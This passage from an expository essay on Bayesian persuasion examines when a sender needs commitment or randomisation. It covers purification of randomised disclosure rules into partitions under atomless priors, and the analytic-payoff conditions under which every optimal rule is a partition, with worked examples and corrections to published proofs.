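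An earlier draft of the paper has the same result for payoffs drawn independently from any atomless distributions, not just uniform ones. The result does depend on independence, and real senders and receivers often have related interests, so the figure of 1/4 is a poor guide to how often a school or a prosecutor would be content with a partition. A receiver who accepts the simple rule does not necessarily benefit either. If 70% of defendants were guilty, the prosecutor could say "convict" every time, and the judge would learn nothing but still agree.

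The sender values randomisation in three quarters of two-action tables, but the gain is very small if every state is unlikely, because some optimal rule splits at most one state. Commitment can still be worth a lot when randomisation adds little. The prosecutor who can also use the last two digits of the case number lowers the probability of conviction by only 0.6 percentage points by sticking to partitions, but would get no convictions under cheap talk.

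### Unfair grades

Kamenica and Lin use the first theorem to study a school whose students each apply to a different employer. A student's relevant attributes, such as ability, are those that matter to employers or affect how much the school gains from placing the student. A grading scheme is fair if students who are alike in every relevant attribute get the same grade. An unfair scheme therefore amounts to randomising, for example by letting grades depend on attendance when attendance is irrelevant.

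Some schools restrict their own grading. The University of Chicago Law School fixes the shares of students who get various grades, and the university's business school caps the average grade in a course at B+. A restriction like this can't give the school more than full commitment would. So if the school gains from it, commitment is valuable, and generically the school's ideal scheme is unfair.

A grade cap is weak evidence that a school would like to grade unfairly. Kamenica and Lin note that a school might impose one because professors give high grades to avoid complaints, a conflict that the model leaves out. A school that can commit only to a grade distribution might also still use a fair scheme. Kamenica and Lin rule this out when the school's payoffs are supermodular, meaning that the gain from a higher action is larger in higher states, but they leave the general case open.

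### Messages that must be true

Verifiable disclosure lies between commitment and cheap talk. The sender learns the state and can then make any true statement about it, however vague. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study a sender who always prefers higher actions. They show that the sender can get its commitment payoff in equilibrium if and only if some optimal rule leads to a single action in each state and gives the sender, in every state, at least what it would get by proving the state.

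To carry out such a rule, the sender says which cell the state is in. It can't name another cell, because that would be false, and the receiver is sceptical of any other statement. The prosecutor's rule fails the first condition. It gets only some innocent defendants convicted, but a prosecutor who could choose the message would always choose the one that leads to conviction.

The second condition can fail too. In the earlier example, a school places its students at two companies with cutoffs of 80 and 40, and does best by giving an A to its top students and a few at the very bottom. No student does worse than with a full transcript, so the school can do this without commitment, provided that it can prove which group a student belongs to. If the cutoffs are instead 90 and 48, the school does best when about 4.8% of students get an A and average exactly 90, while the rest average 48. But 10%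 of students have averages above 90, so at least half of those don't get an A, and the school would rather show their transcripts.

Titova and Zhang show that the second condition is no obstacle when the receiver has only two actions. The sender then always gets its commitment payoff if the prior is atomless, and gets close to it if there are finitely many states and each is unlikely.

### Enforcing a partition and enforcing a lottery

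Deviations from a cutoff rule are easier to detect than deviations from a lottery. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) shows how this affects a sender whose only reason to be honest is its reputation. In the paper's example, a seller meets a new customer each period. One item in three is high quality, and a customer buys if high quality is at least as likely as low. With commitment, the seller would recommend every high-quality item and half of the low-quality ones, and sell two thirds of the time.

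Without commitment, future customers can punish the seller for a bad review by ignoring its advice for a while. To recommend only half of the low-quality items, the seller must be indifferent between recommending them and not. The punishment must therefore cancel the whole gain from each such sale, and the seller earns only 1/3 on average, the same as from honesty. Under a partition, the threat of punishment is enough, and customers never have to carry it out. Best and Quigley prove that, barring coincidences in the payoffs, a patient sender can match its commitment payoff if and only if receivers observe past states perfectly and the optimal rule is a partition. If 10% of reviews were wrong, even an honest seller's average would fall to about 0.30, because customers would sometimes punish it by mistake.

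They also describe ways around this. Suppose the seller privately flips a coin before learning the quality, and the customer sees the result only after deciding whether to buy. If the seller's rule is to say "don't buy" only when quality is low and the coin shows tails, customers can check afterwards whether the seller followed it. With accurate reviews, this restores the full commitment payoff. A rating site that hides the detailed record and publishes only a summary can also restore it. The published version of the paper, *Persuasion for the long run*, concludes that coarse summary statistics can support the commitment outcome without costly punishment.

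Partitions are not always easy to check, either. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) consider a sender whose audience sees only the overall distribution of messages. A university that promised a certain share of A's can't give everyone an A, but it can give the A's to different students. Lin and Liu find that in many such settings no informative rule is credible. A partition's advantage depends on someone being able to compare individual states with individual signals.

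It also matters who does the randomising. In Arieli and Stewart (2025), *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, the sender does not know the state. It privately runs experiments and chooses which results to show, but cannot fake them. The receiver does not know how many experiments the sender ran. In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the receiver adopts it if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. The sender can run one experiment with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and so on. It repeats a test that good products always pass and bad ones pass 20% of the time, and shows a pass if it gets one. A third of bad products get at least one pass, so the receiver's posterior after a pass is exactly 3/4, and the sender gets the same payoff as it would with commitment.

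Arieli and Stewart prove this more generally when the sender can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has some action bad enough to deter deviations. The sender does not need to commit to the lottery here because the test does the randomising. Titova and Zhang similarly find that when the available messages are random, an informed sender can carry out randomised rules, as long as the sender never does worse than it would by proving the state.

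Secret testing can also hurt the sender. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) let the sender commit to one public test, but the sender cannot commit to refrain from further private tests. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many private tests the sender can run, the sender may fall short of its commitment payoff. The problem arises when, after the public test, the sender could gain by testing again and showing only good news. It does not affect the prosecutor's lottery, because a judge who is already convicting can do nothing more for the prosecutor. The problem therefore depends on whether more information could help the sender, and a partition has no special advantage in this model.

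### Infinitely many states or actions

Kamenica and Lin's equivalence relies on finite sets. They note that with an atomless prior and finitely many actions, commitment can be valuable even though some partition is always optimal. The school with cutoffs of 80 and 40 is an example. Under cheap talk it would give everyone an A, the companies would ignore the grades, and the school would earn 0.9 per student instead of 0.925. The proof fails here because the A students average exactly 80. With finitely many states there are only finitely many possible cells, and one would leave the receiver indifferent only by coincidence. With a continuum, the sender can choose a cell that leaves the receiver exactly indifferent. The school does this, so it can't add even a few more weak students to the A's without pulling the average below 80.

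Infinitely many actions cause a similar problem. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the receiver chooses the posterior mean, and the sender wants an action 0.6 above the state. The sender's expected payoff is −0.36 minus the average posterior variance, so full disclosure is the unique optimum and randomising doesn't help. But in state 0 the sender prefers action 1 to action 0, so it would lie if it could, which makes commitment valuable.

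If the receiver could choose only multiples of 0.1, a few false reports of state 1 would not change its action, and the sender would gain a little by randomising, as the theorem implies. When the receiver follows the response condition, however, every change in the posterior can change the action, so a partition can be optimal even though the sender needs commitment to carry it out.

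## Why some partition is optimal when the prior is atomless

With finitely many states, a partition can produce only a few posteriors, and the sender may need to randomise to produce those in between. If the prior is atomless, the sender can divide any group of states as finely as it likes. Two theorems from measure theory then imply that, for any randomised rule with K signals, some partition gives everyone the same expected payoffs.

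### Two theorems about dividing states

If the prior is atomless, any set of states with probability 0.7 contains subsets of every probability from 0 to 0.7. This standard fact appears, for instance, in *The Largest-K-Norm for General Measure Spaces and a DC Reformulation* (2024). Aleksei Lyapunov proved in 1940 that something similar holds for several quantities at once.

Let f_1, ..., f_m be functions of the state with finite averages under the prior. Each set of states A has a vector (E[1_A f_1], ..., E[1_A f_m]), where 1_A equals 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. By Lyapunov's theorem, if the prior is atomless, the vectors of all sets A form a closed and convex region. So for any two sets of states, there is a set whose vector is exactly the average of theirs.

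This fails when the prior has atoms, meaning single states with positive probability. In a figure in *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026), seven indivisible units can be combined in only 127 non-empty ways, so they reach 127 points. The same measure without atoms reaches every point of the surrounding region.

By a stronger form of the theorem, for any function π_1(ω) with values between 0 and 1, there is a set A with E[1_A f_i] = E[π_1 f_i] for every i. This already covers a sender with two signals, since sending signal 1 exactly when ω is in A gives the same averages as sending it with probability π_1(ω).

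Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, extended the result to any finite number of signals. They were working on statistics and game theory, where many proofs need a convex set of strategies and randomising is the usual way to get one. In the notation of disclosure rules, their theorem is as follows. Suppose the prior is atomless and π_1, ..., π_K are non-negative functions that add up to 1 in every state. Then there is a partition π*_1, ..., π*_K such that

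E[π*_k f_i] = E[π_k f_i] for every signal k and every function f_i.

One proof follows an argument that Lindenstrauss published in 1966. The disclosure rules with the same averages as π form a convex set that is compact in a suitable sense, so the set has an extreme point, meaning a rule that is not the average of two other rules in the set.

Suppose this corner rule is not a partition. Then there are two signals, say 1 and 2, and a set E of positive probability on which the rule sends each of them with probability at least some δ > 0. Because the prior is atomless, E splits into m + 1 pieces of positive probability. On piece j, raise π_1 by a small amount c_j and lower π_2 by the same amount. Keeping all the averages unchanged requires

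c_1 E[1_{E_1} f_i] + ... + c_{m+1} E[1_{E_{m+1}} f_i] = 0 for i = 1, ..., m.

These are m linear equations in m + 1 unknowns, so they have a solution in which the c's are not all zero. If the c's are small enough, the sender can make this change or its opposite and still have a valid rule with the same averages. The corner rule is then halfway between two other rules in the set, which contradicts the definition of a corner. So the corner rule must be a partition.

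The same counting argument applies to the linear program for finitely many states, where a corner solution randomises in at most as many states as there are binding constraints. Under an atomless prior, any set of positive probability on which the sender randomises can be split into more pieces of positive probability than there are constraints, so a corner solution does not randomise, except possibly on a set of probability zero.

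### From a randomised rule to a partition

Let π be an optimal disclosure rule with K signals, and let a(k) be the receiver's action after signal k. The functions to preserve are the constant 1 and, for each k, W(a(k),ω) and the components of G(a(k),ω). If the action is a single number and there are five signals, there are eleven functions to preserve.

1. By the theorem of Dvoretzky and his co-authors, some partition π* has the same averages as π for every function on the list.
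2. Because the list includes the constant 1, each signal k has the same probability p_k under both rules.
3. Under π*, the average of G(a(k),ω) after signal k is E[π*_k G(a(k),ω)]/p_k. This equals E[π_k G(a(k),ω)]/p_k, which is 0. So a(k) still satisfies the response condition. That condition has only one solution, so the receiver chooses a(k) as before.
4. The sender's payoff is the sum over k of E[π*_k W(a(k),ω)], which is the same as under π.

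The partition is therefore also optimal. Economists call this replacement purification. Adding U(a(k),ω) to the list also keeps the receiver's expected payoff the same.

The receiver's posteriors generally change, and only the averages on the list stay fixed. In the earlier example with a uniform state, the rule π_1(ω) = 1 − ω and the partition that sends signal 1 between 1/12 and 7/12 both give a posterior mean of 1/3 after signal 1. But the probability that ω is below 1/2 after this signal is 3/4 under the rule and 5/6 under the partition. If someone else cares about that probability, the sender can add to the list the function that equals 1 below 1/2 and 0 above. A partition that sends signal 1 between 5/72 and 4/9 and between 1/2 and 5/8 gives a mean of 1/3 and a probability of 3/4, but its cell for signal 1 consists of two separate intervals instead of one.

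The sender can preserve any finite number of additional averages in this way. For example, a school that must give the same share of A's at each of its two campuses can replace a randomized grading scheme with a deterministic one without breaking that rule.

The proof is just as short when the receiver has finitely many actions. The list then contains the constant 1 and the functions U(b,ω) and W(b,ω) for every action b. The receiver is willing to take a(k) when the linear program's finitely many constraints hold, and each constraint involves only averages of these functions. The partition leaves those averages unchanged, so the receiver has the same best actions, including any ties. Zeng uses the theorem this way in *Derandomization of Persuasion Mechanisms* and extends it to receivers with private information.

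### The prosecutor with a random number

The prosecutor's problem has two states, so the theorem does not apply directly. But suppose each defendant also has a number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of guilt. The state is now the pair (guilt, u), and no single pair has positive probability.

The prosecutor sends the signal "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for each innocent one with u below 3/7. This is a partition, and it gives the signal to the same shares of guilty and innocent defendants as the randomised rule, so the judge convicts 60% of the time. The rate was 59.4% when the prosecutor used the last two digits of a case number instead of the continuous u.

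The randomness now comes from u, which is part of the state. The judge learns exactly what the randomised rule would reveal, and two innocent defendants who differ only in u can still get different signals. In Kamenica and Lin's terms, a school that graded this way would be unfair. The main practical difference from the randomised rule is that anyone who can look up u and the defendant's guilt can check whether the prosecutor followed the rule.

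A common definition of a signal uses the same idea. Zeng notes that Gentzkow and Kamenica defined signals in 2017 as partitions of Ω × [0,1], where the second coordinate serves as u. If the prior on Ω is already atomless, a partition of Ω is enough.

If students' grade averages vary continuously, the school can purify its policy by dividing students by grade average alone, without using an irrelevant number. Students with the same average then get the same grade.

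### What the argument does not need

The proof assumes almost nothing about the sender's payoff. W can be discontinuous and need not be concave. For example, a partition was optimal even for the sender who earned 1 only if the posterior mean was exactly 1/3 or 2/3. Kamenica and Lin rule out coincidences in the payoffs for their results on commitment, but this proof does not need to.

*On Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2005) shows that the original result for statistical decisions holds for any measurable loss function. *On a generalization of the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem* (2017) also allows the set of permitted decisions to vary with the state. This matters for a sender who may not use some signals in some states, such as a regulator who must not call a failing bank sound.

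The theorem does not require the prior to have a density, so it also covers a prior spread along the diagonal of a square. For any finite number of signals, it confirms Rayo and Segal's guess about continuously varying prospects, without the smoothness that Malamud and Schrimpf assume.

The only remaining use of concavity is in the receiver's choice of action. If the action can take any value and U is concave in a, the single equation E[G(a(k),ω) | k] = 0 guarantees that a(k) is the best choice. Without concavity, we have to compare a(k) with infinitely many alternatives, and each comparison involves a different function of ω. The argument still works if U is a finite sum of terms of the form f(ω)h(a), because the averages of the f's given k then determine the result of every comparison.

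Atomless priors also make randomising unnecessary in mechanism design, the study of rules for auctions and other collective choices. In *Equivalence of Stochastic and Deterministic Mechanisms*, Chen, He and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result for finitely many alternatives and agents whose private types are independent and atomless.

### Where the argument stops

#### Atoms

An atom doesn't always force the sender to randomise. Suppose the prosecutor's innocent defendants come in two kinds. For the first kind, there is no evidence, so they form a single state. For the second, the strength of the evidence varies continuously. If each kind makes up 35% of all defendants, the prosecutor can send "guilty" for second-kind defendants who make up 30% of the total, and a partition convicts 60%. If the first kind makes up 50% and the second 20%, reaching 60% requires sending "guilty" for all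 of the second kind and one in five of the first. A partition can't split the first kind, so the best one convicts only 50%.

Zeng points out that any prior splits into an atomic part and an atomless part, and that purification still works on the atomless part. The proof above also shows that if the action is a single number, some optimal rule randomises in at most K states, all of them atoms.

When the atoms are small, a partition can get close to the required averages. *Uniform Roe algebras of uniformly locally finite metric spaces are rigid* (2021), a paper on operator algebras, bounds the error for measures made up of atoms. With m functions and two signals, some set of states gives averages that differ from those of a randomised rule by at most the combined size of m atoms. The paper also cites a theorem by Elton and Hill that bounds the error in terms of atom size.

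Small errors in the averages can still greatly reduce the sender's payoff if the receiver is nearly indifferent between two actions. With two-digit case numbers, the prosecutor wants to include 42.86 of the 100 groups of innocent defendants. Including 42 reduces the prosecutor's payoff only slightly, but including 43 lowers the probability of guilt to 49.9%, and the judge acquits everyone. So the sender has to round in the right direction. When the action varies smoothly with the posterior and W is continuous, small errors have small effects.

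#### Infinitely many averages

The theorem covers finitely many functions, and Zeng notes that Lyapunov's result can fail for an infinite list. For example, suppose ω is uniform on [0,1], the receiver's action is a probability density forecasting ω, and the sender earns 1 if the forecast is either 2(1 − ω) or 2ω, and 0 otherwise. The sender always earns 1 under the rule π_1(ω) = 1 − ω. But after any signal from a partition, the receiver's density is constant on a cell and zero outside it, so the sender earns 0 under every partition.

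This problem arises when the receiver's behaviour after a single signal depends on infinitely many averages. Letting the receiver choose any number as an action does not cause it. The response condition involves a different function G(a,ω) for each action a, but with K signals the receiver takes at most K actions, so only K of these functions matter.

The number of signals matters too. Zeng reports that Khan and Rath extended the theorem to countably many signals in 2009. Zeng also gives an example with a continuum of signals in which no partition is equivalent to a certain randomised rule, even though the prior is atomless.

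### Approximating the payoffs

Malamud and colleagues reached the same conclusion for smooth payoffs in a different way. They first prove that every optimal rule is a partition when payoffs are real analytic functions of the state, apart from special cases. Such functions equal a convergent power series near every point. They then say that some optimal rule is a partition for other payoffs too, by "a simple approximation argument", but their 2021 appendix does not give the argument.

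Malamud and Schrimpf (2022) take analytic payoffs W_n that converge uniformly to W, and an optimal partition π(n) for each. Since the functions π_k(n) lie between 0 and 1, some subsequence converges weakly to a rule π*, meaning that its averages against other functions converge. No rule does better than π(n) when the payoff is W_n, so in the limit no rule does better than π* when the payoff is W. This shows that π* is optimal, but not that it is a partition.

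A weak limit of partitions can be a randomised rule. Suppose we divide [0,1] into 2n equal stripes and send signals 1 and 2 in alternate stripes. As n grows, the share of signal 1 in any fixed interval approaches one half, so the limit is the rule that sends each signal with probability one half in every state. In another proof, Malamud and Schrimpf call the set of partitions "trivially" compact, meaning that any sequence of partitions has a subsequence along which the indicator functions of the cells converge in mean square. The stripes are also a counterexample to this claim. If the number of stripes doubles at each step, each new pattern differs from every earlier one on half of the states, so no subsequence converges in mean square.

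The approximation itself can create such stripes. Suppose ω is uniform on [0,1], there are two signals, the action is the posterior mean, and W_n(a,ω) = a sin(2πnω)/n. Each W_n is analytic, and W_n shrinks to 0 as n grows. The sender wants a high action wherever the sine is positive, but the receiver takes a high action only after a signal that comes mostly from high states. The sender therefore does best by sending the "high" signal when sin(2πnω) exceeds a cutoff that decreases linearly in ω. For large n, the cutoff falls from 1 at about ω = 0.09 to −1 at about 0.91. Between these points the two signals alternate in stripes that get finer as n grows, so the limiting policy randomises in about 82% of states.

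This is a gap in the proof, but the theorem is true. In the example, the limiting payoff is 0 whatever the sender does, so every partition is optimal. In general, π* is optimal, and the prior is atomless because Malamud and Schrimpf assume it has a density, so purifying π* gives an optimal partition. The approximation is then unnecessary, because an optimal rule exists by their compactness argument and can be purified directly.

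### Jumps and atoms in the classic examples

A remark in both versions of the paper attributes the sender's occasional need to randomise to irregular payoffs, citing the classic examples in Kamenica and Gentzkow. In the judge example, the judge's choice does jump when the probability of guilt reaches 1/2, but there are also only two states. Changing one feature at a time shows which matters.

Adding the random number u to the prosecutor's example removes the atoms from the prior, but the judge's choice still jumps at 1/2. With u, the prosecutor reaches a 60% conviction rate using a partition.

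When the prior has atoms, the sender may have to randomise even without a jump, when both players' payoffs are smooth. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the action is the posterior mean, and W(a) = −(a − 1/4)²(a − 3/4)². There are only two partitions: revealing the state gives a payoff of −9/256, and revealing nothing gives −1/256. A rule that sends the signal "high" with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 0 produces posterior means of 3/4 and 1/4, which gives a payoff of 0.

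## When every optimal policy is a partition: the argument from analytic functions

Even when purification guarantees an optimal partition, other optimal rules may randomise, as one did for the sender who wanted a posterior mean of exactly 1/3 or 2/3. Malamud and colleagues give conditions under which randomising always leaves the sender worse off. Their proof uses the fact that a sender who mixes two signals must be indifferent between them. With well-behaved payoffs, a sender who is indifferent on a small region of states must be indifferent everywhere.

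### The conditions

The state is a number or a vector in an open set Ω, and the prior has a positive density on Ω. The receiver's marginal payoff G must fall in the action a at a rate that is neither too small nor too large. If the action is a single number, the slope of G in a must always lie between −1/ε and −ε for some ε > 0. For example, G = g(ω) − a has slope −1.

This condition gives the receiver exactly one best action after each signal. To prove it, Malamud and colleagues start from any guess a and repeatedly replace it with a + δE[G(a,ω) | k], for a small δ > 0. Each step shrinks the distance between any two guesses by at least a fixed proportion, so all guesses converge to the same action, which satisfies the response condition. This action also changes smoothly with small changes to the sender's rule.

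The payoffs W and G must be real analytic in ω for each fixed action, meaning that near every state each equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are real analytic. A function with a kink or a jump is not, and neither is a function that is constant on one interval and varies on the next, even if the two parts join smoothly.

The last condition is that W and G are in generic position. This means that for any two different actions a and b, there are no numbers α and β with

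W(a,ω) − W(b,ω) = αG(a,ω) + βG(b,ω) for every state ω.

If the action is a vector, G has several components and each gets its own coefficient.

Suppose the action is the posterior mean, so G = ω − a. The right-hand side is then always a straight line in ω, and it can be any straight line. The sender's payoff W = aω² passes the test because the difference between two actions is (a − b)ω², which is not a straight line. W = aω fails, and so does any payoff that depends only on the action, since W(a) − W(b) is then a constant.

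The result of the test also depends on the receiver. For the receiver who minds errors more in high states, G = (1+ω)(ω − a), so the right-hand side is always 1 + ω times a straight line. A non-zero constant doesn't have this form. A sender with W = a² therefore passes with this receiver, whose actions lie between 0 and 1, but fails with a receiver who matches the posterior mean.

### Shifting probability between two signals

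Suppose an optimal rule randomises, and that its signals all lead to different actions. Then there are two signals, k and l, and a set I of positive probability on which the rule sends each of them with probability at least some δ > 0. For any bounded function η(ω) that is zero outside I, raising π_k by tη and lowering π_l by tη gives another valid rule when t is close enough to zero, whether positive or negative.

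In the states affected by the shift, the receiver takes a(k) more often and a(l) less often, or the reverse. This direct effect changes the sender's expected payoff by E[η(W(a(k),ω) − W(a(l),ω))] per unit of t.

The shift also changes which states lie behind each signal, so the receiver's actions move. Write G_a and W_a for the derivatives of G and W with respect to a. Differentiating the response condition E[(π_k + tη)G(a(k),ω)] = 0 at t = 0 gives

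da(k)/dt = −E[ηG(a(k),ω)] / E[π_k G_a(a(k),ω)].

The denominator is negative, so a(k) rises if the added states are ones in which the receiver would like a higher action. A higher a(k) affects the sender in every state that leads to signal k, and is worth E[π_k W_a(a(k),ω)] per unit. Define the multiplier

x_k = E[π_k W_a(a(k),ω)] / E[π_k G_a(a(k),ω)].

The indirect effect through signal k is then −x_k E[ηG(a(k),ω)]. Signal l contributes the same kind of term with the opposite sign, so the sender's payoff changes at the rate

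E[η(L_k − L_l)], where L_k(ω) = W(a(k),ω) − x_k G(a(k),ω).

L_k(ω) is the sender's full value from using signal k in state ω. For a receiver whose action is the posterior mean, it equals W(a(k),ω) + m_k(ω − a(k)), where m_k is the sender's marginal gain from a higher action, averaged over the states in which signal k is sent. The second term is the effect on the sender's payoff in the other states that share the signal, because adding a state above a(k) raises the receiver's action in all of them.

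Since the rule is optimal, no shift can raise the payoff, so the rate must be zero for every η. Let η equal L_k − L_l on I, with I chosen so that this difference is bounded. The rate is then the average of (L_k − L_l)² over I, which is zero only if L_k = L_l in almost every state in I. So the sender can mix two signals only where their full values are equal.

Multipliers of this kind also appear when the number of signals is unlimited. In *Persuasion and Matching*, Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2023) show that when the state and the action are both single numbers, an optimal rule sends each state to an action that maximises W(a,ω) + q(a)G(a,ω), where q(a) is the value to the sender of loosening the response condition at a. Their formula for q(a) is the one above for x_k with the sign reversed.

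### An example with two signals

Suppose ω is uniform on [0,1], the receiver's action a is the posterior mean, and the sender's payoff is W(a,ω) = −(a − ω²)². The receiver wants the action to equal ω, while the sender wants the lower value ω². The difference W(a,ω) − W(b,ω) equals 2(a − b)ω² plus a constant. This is not a straight line in ω when a ≠ b, so the payoffs are in generic position.

Suppose the sender has two signals and signal 2 leads to the higher action. Then L_2 − L_1 equals 2(a(2) − a(1))ω² plus a straight line in ω. This quadratic is zero in at most two states, so the sender can't be indifferent between the signals on a set of positive probability, and every optimal rule is a partition. The quadratic also opens upwards, so the states that lead to signal 1 form a single interval.

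Suppose this interval runs from 0 to a cut at c. The payoff after signal k is −a(k)² + 2a(k)E[ω² | k] − E[ω⁴ | k], and the last term averages 1/5 whatever the rule. Below the cut the mean of ω is c/2 and the mean of ω² is c²/3. Above it they are (1+c)/2 and (1+c+c²)/3. Weighting the cells by their probabilities, c and 1 − c, gives the payoff

1/12 + c/12 + c²/4 − c³/3 − 1/5.

Its derivative, 1/12 + c/2 − c², is zero at c = (1/2 + √(7/12))/2 ≈ 0.632. The receiver then chooses 0.316 or 0.816. The multipliers are 0.366 and 0.278, and L_2 − L_1 is about ω² + 0.088ω − 0.455. This difference is zero at 0.632 and −0.72. The second root is outside the state space, so the sender is indifferent only at the cut.

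An interval for signal 1 could also start above 0. If both of its ends were inside the state space, the sender would have to be indifferent at both, so the interval could be at most 1/3 wide. The sender's loss under any such rule is at least about 0.061.

The sender's expected loss, E[(a − ω²)²], under different rules is as follows.

| Rule | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.1167 |
| Cut at 0.632, with a coin toss for states within 0.1 of it | 0.0549 |
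| Cut at 0.5 | 0.0542 |
| Cut at 0.632 | 0.0483 |
| Full disclosure | 0.0333 |
| One signal for all states below 0.375, full disclosure above | 0.0322 |

The second row shows how much the sender loses by randomising. Under that rule the actions are 0.324 and 0.802, and L_2 − L_1 is about 0.095 at ω = 0.7 and −0.096 at ω = 0.55. The sender should therefore send signal 2 more often at ω = 0.7 and less often at ω = 0.55, until the region of mixing disappears.

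The last row shows that full disclosure isn't ideal for this sender even with unlimited signals. In low states ω² hardly changes, so an action that follows ω exactly varies more than the sender wants.

### From a small region to every state

In the example, the difference between L_1 and L_2 was a quadratic, which has at most two zeros. In general L_k − L_l is some real analytic function of ω, because it is a sum of multiples of real analytic functions. Malamud and colleagues then use a known fact, that a real analytic function that is zero on a set of positive volume is zero everywhere. So if L_k = L_l on the set I, then in every state

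W(a(k),ω) − W(a(l),ω) = x_k G(a(k),ω) − x_l G(a(l),ω).

Generic position rules this out, because a(k) and a(l) are different. So the optimal rule can't randomise.

When the state is a single number, the fact about zeros follows from the power series. If infinitely many zeros accumulate at a point, every derivative there is zero. The power series at that point is then zero, so the function is zero nearby and, by repeating the argument, on the whole interval.

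Mityagin (2015), in *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function*, gives a short proof, for any number of dimensions, that the zeros of a real analytic function have no volume unless the function is zero everywhere. If it is not zero everywhere, some derivative is non-zero at each zero. A non-zero derivative of the lowest possible order is the derivative of a function that is zero at the same point, either the original function or one of its lower-order derivatives. Near that point, the zeros of this lower-order function form a surface with one dimension fewer than the space, which has no volume. The original function has only countably many derivatives, so countably many such pieces of surface cover all of its zeros, and together they have no volume.

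*The probability of entanglement* (2007) proves the same fact by slicing the space into parallel lines. If the lines run in a suitable direction, the function has only isolated zeros on each line near a given point. Every slice of the zero set then has length zero, so the whole set has volume zero.

Mityagin notes that the result also holds for certain larger "quasi-analytic" classes of smooth functions, whose derivatives can't grow too fast. The argument about signals uses only this property of analytic functions, so it also applies to payoffs in these classes.

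#### A tie that smooth payoffs can hide

Smoothness alone is not enough. Let ω be uniform on [0,1], let the receiver choose the posterior mean, and give the sender two signals. Define r(ω) as (ω − 1/4)³ below 1/4, as 0 from 1/4 to 3/4, and as (ω − 3/4)³ above 3/4. This function is twice continuously differentiable, but it isn't real analytic. Let the sender's payoff be

W(a,ω) = S(a)r(ω) − P(a), with P(a) = (a − 5/16)²(a − 11/16)²,

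where S(a) is the area under the graph of P from 0 to a, so S increases with a. The term −P(a) makes the sender want an action of 5/16 or 11/16. The other term makes it prefer the higher of these when ω is above 3/4 and the lower when ω is below 1/4.

Suppose the sender uses signal 1 below 1/4 and signal 2 above 3/4, and tosses a coin for every state in between. After signal 2, the state is equally likely to come from the top quarter, with mean 7/8, or from the middle half, with mean 1/2, so the posterior mean is 11/16. After signal 1 it is 5/16. In every state the receiver takes an action that gives the sender the highest payoff possible in that state. Since |r| is at most 1/64, an action beyond 5/16 or 11/16 would lose more through P than it gained through S. The rule is therefore optimal, even though it randomises in half of the states.

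The payoffs are in generic position, because W(a,ω) − W(b,ω) is a constant plus a non-zero multiple of r, and r is not a straight line. The only condition that fails is analyticity. Some partitions are also optimal. For example, the sender can replace the coin toss by sending signal 2 between 3/8 and 5/8 and signal 1 in the rest of the middle half.

If we replace r(ω) with (ω − 1/2)⁹⁹, every optimal rule is still a partition, because this function is real analytic. But the function is so close to zero in the middle half that the coin-toss rule loses less than 10⁻⁶⁰. So the theorem proves that randomising lowers the sender's payoff, but it gives no positive lower bound on the loss.

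### Where the conditions need tightening

#### A state space in several pieces

Mityagin states the fact about zeros for a connected open set, meaning one that is in one piece, but Malamud and colleagues assume only that Ω is open. If Ω has two separate pieces, a function can equal 0 on one and 1 on the other and still be real analytic, because analyticity depends only on how the function behaves near each point.

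This makes their theorem false as stated. Removing the points 1/4 and 3/4 from the state space in the coin-toss example makes no difference to the sender or the receiver, because the points have probability zero. After the removal, r is a polynomial on each of the three remaining pieces, and so real analytic on the whole space. All of the theorem's conditions hold, but the coin-toss rule is still optimal.

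We can repair the theorem by requiring either that Ω be connected or that W and G be in generic position on each piece of Ω. The second version matters for a lender whose borrowers are firms or households, each with a separate range of credit risks. The condition might hold on Ω as a whole while the lender's payoff still allows ties among households.

#### Signals that lead to the same action

Malamud and colleagues assume "without loss of generality" that different signals lead to different actions. This is harmless for finding one optimal partition, because the sender can merge two signals that lead to the same action. But a claim about every optimal rule must also cover rules in which two signals lead to the same action.

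Suppose ω is uniform on [0,1], the receiver's action a is the posterior mean, and the sender's payoff is W = (a − 1/2)³ω² − (a − 1/2)². The payoffs are real analytic and in generic position. The first term of W is never more than half the size of the second, so W is 0 if a = 1/2 and negative otherwise. The sender therefore does best by revealing nothing. With two signals, it can do this by always sending signal 1 or by tossing a coin in every state to choose the signal, so a randomised rule is also optimal.

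So the theorem's conclusion should be that every optimal rule becomes a partition after the sender merges signals with the same action. When the action is a single number, merging is unnecessary under the extra condition that W_a(a,ω), as a function of ω, is never a combination of G(a,ω) and G_a(a,ω). This condition is the limit of generic position as b approaches a. Under this condition, if two signals led to the same action, the sender could re-sort the states between them so that the action stayed the same but the multipliers differed. L_k and L_l would then differ, and the sender could gain by shifting probability.

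Kolotilin and colleagues use a stronger version of this requirement, the twist condition. The values of W_a, G and G_a at any three distinct states must be linearly independent whenever the action lies strictly between the receiver's best actions in the lowest and highest of those states. They prove that, under this condition and with an unlimited number of signals, no optimal signal pools more than two states. Without the condition, some optimal rule still pools at most two states per signal, because the sender can split any larger pool into pairs that lead to the same action, but a sender with only K signals can't do this.

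The sender who wants the action ω² meets the twist condition, because the values of ω², ω and 1 at any three different states are linearly independent. Kolotilin and colleagues assume that the sender always prefers higher actions. This sender does not, but could still gain by splitting the pool of states below 0.375 into two signals with the same mean but different averages of ω², and then re-sorting states between them. The best rule with unlimited signals therefore loses less than 0.0322.

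#### How rare the exceptions are

Malamud and colleagues say that generic position holds for generic W and G. Their support is a footnote stating, without proof, that the exceptions are nowhere dense in the space of continuous functions. Malamud and Schrimpf, who moved this half of the theorem to an appendix in 2022, repeat the footnote unchanged. If the exceptions were nowhere dense, there would be an open region without exceptions near any pair of payoff functions.

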